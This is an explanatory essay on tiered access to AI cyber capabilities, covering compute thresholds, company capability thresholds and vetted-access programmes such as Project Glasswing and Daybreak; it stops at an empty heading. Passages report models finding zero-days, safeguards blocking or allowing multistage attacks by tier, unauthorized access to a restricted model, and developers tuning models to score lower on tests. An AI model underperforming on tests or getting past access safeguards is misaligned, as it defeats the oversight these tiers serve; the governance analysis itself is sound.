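# Tiered Access Rules for AI Capabilities and Their Erosion as Capabilities Spread

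## What access tiers are and how they can stop tracking risk

An access tier is a category of AI model, or of user, that determines who may use a capability and on what conditions. Companies and governments set up tiers when they think a model could help some users do useful work and others do serious harm. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because a model that finds software flaws for people who repair them will find the same flaws for people who want to break in.

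In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organizations, but withheld it from the general public. Anthropic said at the time, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it expected similar capabilities to spread before long. In August the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution about its figures, but a company has little commercial reason to report that a downloadable rival nearly matches its restricted product.

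Whether the tier around Mythos still kept anything dangerous out of reach by then depends on whom Anthropic had shut out and what those people could get elsewhere. Every tier faces some version of this problem, because a category that once separated dangerous from harmless access may stop doing so as the technology spreads.

### From staged release to structured access

The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-2, a program that writes text. It published the smaller versions first because it thought they would produce less convincing fake news. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that OpenAI called this a "staged release" and wanted people to have time to study the effects of each version before the next one came out.

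OpenAI had in effect sorted its models by size, which was a crude criterion. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and that OpenAI could not control what people did with a copy once they had it. His wider argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a working tool. Its parameters, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour, form a file that people can copy, share and run on a suitable computer. Shevlane saw no "sweet spot" in sharing only part of the information, because a recipient would have either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate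 text, so people could not use it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

Shevlane proposed instead that the developer keep the file and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. He compared this arrangement, called hosted access, to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It requires use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. It also requires controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy. OpenAI already ran GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in roughly this way. It approved users, sorted their proposed uses into those it considered safe, those it forbade and those it would judge case by case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane also mentioned the possibility of tiered access for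 different types of actor.

The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, also called weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. Unlike a host, the developer can't withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, which is why Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the resulting spread irreversible in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

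Structured access controls restrict only the users of one developer's model, so they cannot stop a second developer from independently training a model with the same abilities and putting it online.

### The four parts of a tier

Whoever sets up an access tier has to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, who gets access and who can change the rules later.

An access tier may depend on a measured property of the model, such as its training compute or its tested ability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can work it out from their hardware and training plans before the model exists. Tested ability, such as the share of known software flaws for which the model can write a working attack, measures the danger more directly, but somebody has to build the test and run it on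 a finished or nearly finished model.

A tier can also depend on who the user is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, with Fable available to the general public and Mythos to vetted organizations. No measurement of the underlying model could distinguish these tiers, because they are based on who the user is.

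The line is the criterion and the value that separate one tier from the next. The value is a number when the criterion is compute or a test score, but it is usually a piece of evidence when the criterion applies to people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers for security work. An individual who researches software flaws can enter the lowest tier with a government photo ID and a description of the work. The middle tier, which covers offensive testing, is only for organizations, and a testing firm has to show something like a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. An applicant for the highest tier, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids, must show authority to test such systems and list the tasks that the middle tier does not permit.

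Outsiders can read those criteria, but they can't always see where a government sets its threshold. In June 2026 the US president signed an executive order under which the government would examine certain advanced models before release, and the threshold for selecting them is classified. RUSI objects mainly to tiers without accountability, rather than to tiering itself. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse exists for those denied access. A secret threshold also makes it harder to tell whether the threshold still works, because nobody outside government can compare it with what models can now do.

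Who has access can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic began with roughly 50 organizations and in June set out to add about 150 more, as its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced. Someone other than the developer can also decide who gets access. Later that month, OpenAI offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

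The power to change a tier's line is easy to overlook at first, but it matters most once the technology has advanced. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company can therefore correct a bad line quickly and without giving the people affected any say. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that hosted access concentrates power in developers. He replied that publishing a model does not distribute that power either, because each user gains the freedom to use the technology but no influence over how others use it. He proposed putting access decisions inside a wider framework where governments or independent bodies set the standards. This is a fair answer on legitimacy, but it would probably make changes slower, because a legislature or standards body will seldom revise a line as fast as a company can.

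### Limits on access and duties on developers

Some rules sort models into categories and require developers to report training runs, test models or hand over documents, but don't restrict who can use the models. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission's AI Office can request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. An access limit instead applies to users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer.

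One threshold can serve both purposes, and the American executive order comes close to using one this way. Its threshold determines which models are selected for a government security review of up to 30 days, a form of testing that is voluntary on paper. It also gives the government access to those models before any other trusted partner. A legislator who has set a numerical threshold for reporting can later attach a ban or a licence requirement to it with little further drafting.

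Evidence that a capability has spread is a much stronger argument against limiting access to a model than against imposing duties on its developer. Suppose that developers must test every model above a compute threshold, and that a foreign company then publishes an equally capable model. The government still learns from the tests what the domestic models can do, and continuing them mostly takes staff time. If the rule instead bars customers from the domestic models, those customers go on losing something useful while an attacker can download the foreign one. Neither rule covers a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

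### How a line erodes

Erosion is the weakening over time of the match between a tier and the risk it was meant to contain. (A line can also be wrong from the first day, as size arguably was for GPT-2.) Much of it comes from falling training costs, for which Pilz and colleagues give a simple model. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute, b the number of operations this buys, and p the performance of the finished model. Then

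b = h(i) and p = f(b), so that p = f(h(i)),

where h stands for the price performance of hardware (how many operations a given sum buys) and f for the efficiency of the algorithms (how much performance a given number of operations yields). Both functions rise over time. A fixed budget therefore yields better models each year, and a fixed level of performance becomes affordable to more developers. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

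Cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken a line measured in operations in different ways. When chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train above the line, but the rule still applies to them. When algorithms improve, a developer can reach the dangerous level of performance without crossing the line. In image recognition, the compute needed for that 93% halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, though this rate comes from one narrow task and may not hold for others. Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, a measurable score that rises smoothly, from capability, meaning what a model can do in the world, which may appear abruptly. The efficiency trend therefore shows how a compute line will fail, but it can't be used to predict when.

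The frontier moves as well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. Developers with the largest budgets also gain from better algorithms and tend to stay ahead, except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Unless someone raises the threshold, ordinary models will eventually cross one that only frontier models crossed when the rule took effect.

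An invented example shows the three forms that erosion takes. A country allows only licensed firms to use models trained with more than 100 units of compute, because a model then needs 100 units to be able to break into payroll software. One domestic model, Alder, was trained with 120 units and can do it. Over the next eighteen months, better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, so training a model with the same ability takes 25 units.

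A domestic start-up trains Birch on 30 units. Birch is well below the line, so it is open to everyone, even though it can break into payroll software. This is under-coverage, which means that models below the line have the capability the line was meant to restrict.

A foreign company trains Cedar on 130 units and publishes its parameters. Cedar would fall in the restricted tier if the country's law applied to the company, but it does not. This is an example of outside supply, in which people can get a restricted capability from a source the rule does not reach.

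Alder still requires a licence. An attacker who cannot get it loses nothing, because Birch and Cedar do the same job, but an unlicensed firm that wants to use Alder to check its own payroll system has to do without it. This is over-coverage, in which models above the line no longer add to the risk. Here it follows from the other two forms, but it can also occur alone. If the makers of payroll software had fixed the flaws that these models exploit, Alder would be harmless to payroll systems even if it had no substitute.

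Changing the threshold would not fix every case. Lowering it to 25 units would restrict Birch, but it would also restrict every harmless model between 25 and 100 units and leave Alder restricted. Raising it to 150 units would free Alder but leave Birch unrestricted. No threshold would affect Cedar, because the problem there is jurisdiction.

The example assumes that Alder and Cedar do the same job. Real cases are less clear-cut, mainly because a substitute is seldom equal in every respect. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported Z.ai's own unverified scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead at identifying software flaws and well behind at turning them into working attacks. If those scores are right, a tier that withheld Mythos 5 had by then lost most of its effect on finding flaws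 but kept a good part of its effect on building attacks.

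## Lines drawn on training compute

Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly sorted AI models by training compute rather than by tested ability. A regulator can learn how much compute a model will be trained with before the model exists.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for basing the lines on training compute. Researchers have found patterns, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text. Models with smaller errors can usually do more, including more harm. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer might adjust a model to score lower on a particular test without weakening it much, but cutting compute while keeping the same algorithms produces a weaker model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the training data or the model's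 design.

The amount of compute also indicates how much money a developer has. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and any computing outside the main run. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and small firms.

### How to estimate a model's compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the standard approximation for large language models:

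C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens:

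C ≈ 6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24

This falls just short of 10^25. One trillion more tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 9.6 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.2 × 10^25. This margin matters little for most models, because compute varies between models by factors of ten or a hundred, but it leaves the status of models near the threshold uncertain.

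A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations.

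In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, which is much smaller than the total. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, but most of them sit in 256 "experts" per layer, of which only eight are active at a time. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that the policies of the time did not specify whether to count total or active parameters.

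### What the current lines trigger

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

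The Act itself sets the line at 10^25 and presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole European market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or of learning that the model will cross it, which can be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers lose the exemptions they have below the line. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

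Under the Act, a developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced despite its compute, but it has to comply while the Commission decides. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if it judges the model equivalent in capability or impact.

In the United States, the current compute thresholds are set by state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks or behaviour) by the developer. Developers of such models must publish a report on each model when they release it, tell the state about serious safety incidents and not punish employees who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must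 also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow California's design. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires independent audits. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and large developers have until January 2028 to adopt a risk framework and begin the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states.

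The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies developing a model above that line to notify the federal government, report how they protected its weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the line was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

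All of these rules impose duties on developers and leave access alone, which limits the harm that a badly placed line can do.

### Harmless models above the line

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model known to have passed 10^25. In July 2024, Hooker expected the EU's line to affect only a handful of models when it took effect. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at that scale. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Its median for 10^26, California's line, is 81.

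The Act's own definition gives a better reason to suspect over-coverage than the rising count does, since all of the counted models could be dangerous. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says it does not take this to mean a fixed level. The compute line, however, stays fixed until the Commission changes it. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in roughly twenty months. At that pace, a model just above 10^25 does not stay among the most advanced for long, but the Act still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

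A developer in this position can contest the classification but has to prove its case. It can use evidence such as test scores, but not its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that none exists. Large companies can easily afford such a dispute, but it may burden small ones, which are increasingly likely to cross the line. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that has continued, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 now costs about half as much. California's revenue condition exempts small companies from the heaviest duties regardless of chip prices.

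Order 14110's compute threshold for biology models was probably too low from the start. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, and several other models came within a factor of ten. Hooker found no sign that these models were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers could also easily avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Their model would then fall outside the order's definition of a biological model and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica-120B, a science model that can work with biological sequences, probably fell outside the definition for this reason.

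### Capable models below the line

Under-coverage is harder to see because nobody has to report a model that falls below the line. The evidence for it is mostly indirect and comes from models that improved a great deal without a matching rise in compute.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the work of improving a model after pre-training, which is the long initial run on a mass of text. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may not last. Both models were probably above the EU's line, but a regulator that drew a line between them would have examined GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

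GLM-5.3 is a purer example, because its developer, Z.ai, says that only post-training changed. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the technology company noze, quotes Z.ai's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". By Z.ai's own figures, the number of tasks solved on one test of cyberattack skills rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai also says that it scaled up post-training, so these gains may have taken a lot of compute.

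Whether such an improvement counts under the EU's rules depends on who makes it. Suppose that a base model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations and that another company then trains it further. The Commission expects that company to take on a developer's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute:

1.2 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^24

Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used in pre-training, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP here, about 3% of what the rule requires. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%, less than half the requirement. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original compute, and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

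The fraction is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a modification that uses less compute could in principle count. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines do not specify whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together. A company that made three modifications of 15% each would have used 45% of the original compute without reaching a third in any one of them. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

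Orrick reads the guidelines to mean that if nobody reaches the threshold, the original developer remains responsible for changes others make. The developer of an open-weight model would then be responsible for changes it may never hear about.

The one-third rule would not apply to GLM-5.3, because Z.ai improved its own model. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If GLM-5.2 was already above 10^25, Z.ai's duty to assess its risks continues and covers the abilities that post-training added. If it was below, the presumption depends only on total training compute. A base model of 7 × 10^24, for instance, would need another 3 × 10^24 of post-training to reach the line. With less than that, the model could become far better at attacking computers without triggering the presumption.

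Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. If a developer could do the same with a teacher trained on 10^26 operations, the student would need only 3 × 10^24. That student would fall below the line under the EU's counting method, which doesn't require the developer to include the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT is an old and very small model, though, and 3% may be far too optimistic for a current one.

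Finally, people can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason longer, having it produce many answers and keeping the best, or connecting it to search engines and other tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these techniques among the ways a model's risk can change without more training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. At the lower figure, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with 10^25. Better algorithms have a similar effect across the industry.

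### A first filter or a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses. Compute correlates with a model's errors, errors with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". They defend it only as a first filter. A regulator uses compute to set aside the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and then tests the rest more carefully. The results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions to apply as soon as a model crosses the compute line, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

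This follows a sensible principle that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements, while burdensome or permanent ones should depend on a more precise measure. Other areas of regulation work this way. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a polluted site, it first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and carries out a full study only if they do. The EU requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users there, although a platform's size does not show that it does any harm.

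Hooker thinks compute lines in their present form are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models and so has a commercial interest in where the lines fall. She notes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and she doubts that anyone could justify a particular value, because researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Compute also doesn't reflect safety training, so two models with the same compute fall on the same side of the line even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A single line can also penalise developers who serve many languages, because each additional language takes more compute.

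Treating compute lines as a first filter answers these objections fairly well, since they all concern models that a regulator might examine without good reason. An unnecessary examination wastes some effort, but the regulator can find and correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler therefore criticise Hooker for paying too little attention to the purpose of compute lines.

Some of Hooker's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because comparing models by size alone can't show that compute has stopped tracking ability. She shows that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model that beats a large one may have used more compute. The Commission gives the example of a language model with 600 million parameters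 that used more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

Her point about what happens after pre-training is much stronger, and the first-filter defence does not answer it. If a dangerous model falls below the line, the regulator never examines it in the careful second stage. Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute would make this problem worse. They argue that fine-tuning adds little to the total, that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that developers could not practically recalculate the figure for every modified version. The first argument was reasonable in 2024, but it looks much weaker after GPT-5 and GLM-5.3. Their method would count the same compute for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The EU's cumulative total at least rises when a developer uses a lot of compute for post-training.

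Critics still have to offer something better for the first stage. Hooker proposes a line that moves with the field and an index that combines several measures of performance. Such an index would probably track danger more closely, but calculating it requires testing a model that already exists. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the alternatives would hurt start-ups. With a compute line that rises slowly, only a handful of the largest developers have to pay for safety tests. Without one, regulators would have to ask many more companies to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. This argument depends on the line rising, but the EU's line has not changed since the Act set it.

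The Commission's power to designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is the EU's main protection against the threshold missing dangerous models. But the Commission must first learn that a model is dangerous, and developers below the threshold have no duty to test for systemic risks or report them. The Commission therefore has to rely on its own inquiries, its scientific panel or outside researchers who happen to study the model.

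## Company tiers based on tested capability and vetted users

Companies that build frontier models test them for dangerous abilities before release, so they can catch a risky model that falls below a compute threshold. They compare the results with their own capability thresholds, choose safeguards to match, and decide which customers may use the model with fewer safeguards. These companies know far more about their models than a regulator who sees only a compute figure, but they also have a commercial interest in each of these decisions.

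### What the thresholds describe

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, given tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. (A zero-day is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is an attack that uses a flaw.) A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical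 model it must also have them during development.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a comparable pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a stronger group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, produce weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

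OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do by itself, while Anthropic's two levels describe how much a model helps a particular kind of person. This difference matters once a capability has spread. If testers measure help against what people can already get elsewhere, a model could drop back below CB-1 when an equally helpful model becomes freely available. But a model that can break into well-defended systems unaided stays Critical even if many others can do the same.

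Neither company's definitions contain a number, so each company has to judge whether its test results amount to "many" systems or "significant" help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work. OpenAI had used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine them to escape one of the browser's protective barriers. The model had also found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges. OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical.

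Three weeks later, OpenAI rated its new general model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that Astra, too, had found two zero-days and combined them. An OpenAI vice president told reporters that Astra could do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The ratings presumably differed because Astra could work across more systems and more independently, but outsiders cannot tell how much breadth or independence OpenAI requires for a Critical rating.

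### What a failed test leaves open

A successful attack in a realistic test shows that a model has the ability. A failure shows much less, because better tools or more attempts might have produced a success. Let s be the best result testers have obtained, c the result the model could achieve with the best possible methods, and T the threshold. Then

s ≤ c.

If a model's test score is at or above the threshold, the model has crossed it, because its true capability is at least as high as its score. If the score is below the threshold, its true capability could be on either side. To declare the model safe, the company has to argue that better methods could not raise the score to the threshold. That argument gets weaker as models improve, until the company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed.

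A short test is one reason s may be too low. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw in V8 into a complete attack, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber when OpenAI allowed 300 turns. The gap narrowed at 600 turns, so the shorter test probably understated what GPT-5.6-Cyber could do.

Refusals can completely hide what a model is able to do. On the RemoteExploitBench test, Astra refused every task under the safeguards of a lower access tier, while GPT-6 Cyber, a later specialist model, completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra's score of zero reflects its safeguards, and testers have to get past its refusals to measure its ability.

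Some tests also have very few runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. With two successes in ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% (a 95% confidence interval). The test therefore could not establish which model was better, or whether GPT-5.5 would pass a 50% threshold.

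In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave roughly the kind of help CB-1 now describes, so it applied stricter safeguards without concluding that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI similarly slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, telling Axios that the model might meet the Critical threshold. It rated Astra Critical in September.

This is a reasonable precaution, since a company can remove unnecessary safeguards later but cannot undo an attack. However, the tier will include some models from the start that never had the ability. Moving a model out of the tier is also harder than putting it in, because that takes evidence that the model lacks the ability, which tests are bad at providing.

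When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited what the model had done rather than any threshold. The model had, for example, found thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also said it still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Without those safeguards, it could limit misuse only by restricting who had the model.

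### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the resulting programme Project Glasswing and chose its members. Fortune (2026) names Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the launch partners. The initial membership figure often given in press reports, 40 organizations, excludes the launch partners. Members could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

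For the expansion in June, Anthropic looked for organizations with software that would cause catastrophic harm to others if attacked. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how well it had applied its criterion. Unauthorized users have reportedly gained access to Mythos despite these controls.

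Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first relaxed safeguards only on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic merged the two programmes into the current three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that all three include Claude Mythos 5.1. The tiers therefore differ in what the safeguards allow.

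Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) shows how large those differences are. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each, and varied only the safeguards. Without membership, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier, Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

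The challenges are offensive and Defense Access covers only defensive work, so the 46 blocks are mostly what Anthropic intended. With these blocks, members of the lowest tier can use a very powerful model but not most of its offensive ability.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI took a different view of who should get access, and its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organizations. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could examine compiled software for flaws without the source code.

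In May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) illustrated with a published flaw in a popular web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. For verified defenders, GPT-5.5 wrote an exploit for use in a test environment but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, would also run the exploit against a live target.

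OpenAI renamed the levels in August. Daybreak Blue, the level for most defenders, relaxed the safeguards on general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added access to the specialist models. Members of either level had to verify their identity, sign legal attestations, keep to approved uses and accept monitoring. From September, individual members also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal.

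Astra's Critical rating led to tighter limits. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but kept its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. The company warned that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and acknowledged that the limits would prevent some useful defensive work.

By late November, OpenAI was applying the same safeguards to Astra users with Blue access as to the general public, unless their organization also had Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, those safeguards applied to Blue users even if their organization had Red approval, and only Red access reduced refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rated Critical, required a separate approval in addition to Red.

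The two companies had the following conditions in late 2026. Help Net Security and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* are the sources for Anthropic, and OpenAI is the source for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity check, data retention |
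| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized simulated attacks | Business check, phishing-resistant login, data retention |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A few organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids | The fewest blocks | Joint review with the US government, data retention |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Fewer refusals on older and smaller general models | Identity and trust checks, internal use only |
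| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Review of the organization and its planned work, internal use only |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red members with separate approval | The strongest specialist model | Verified security setup, approved network addresses for programming access |

Data retention lets Anthropic look for misuse after the fact, but it is awkward for security firms because their prompts may describe unpatched flaws in their clients' systems. Anthropic planned to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, it exempted organizations it had already approved to use its newest Fable and Mythos models without retention.

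Some activities stay off limits in the higher tiers. For example, Anthropic blocks Red Team members from deploying ransomware, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards for Red members.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

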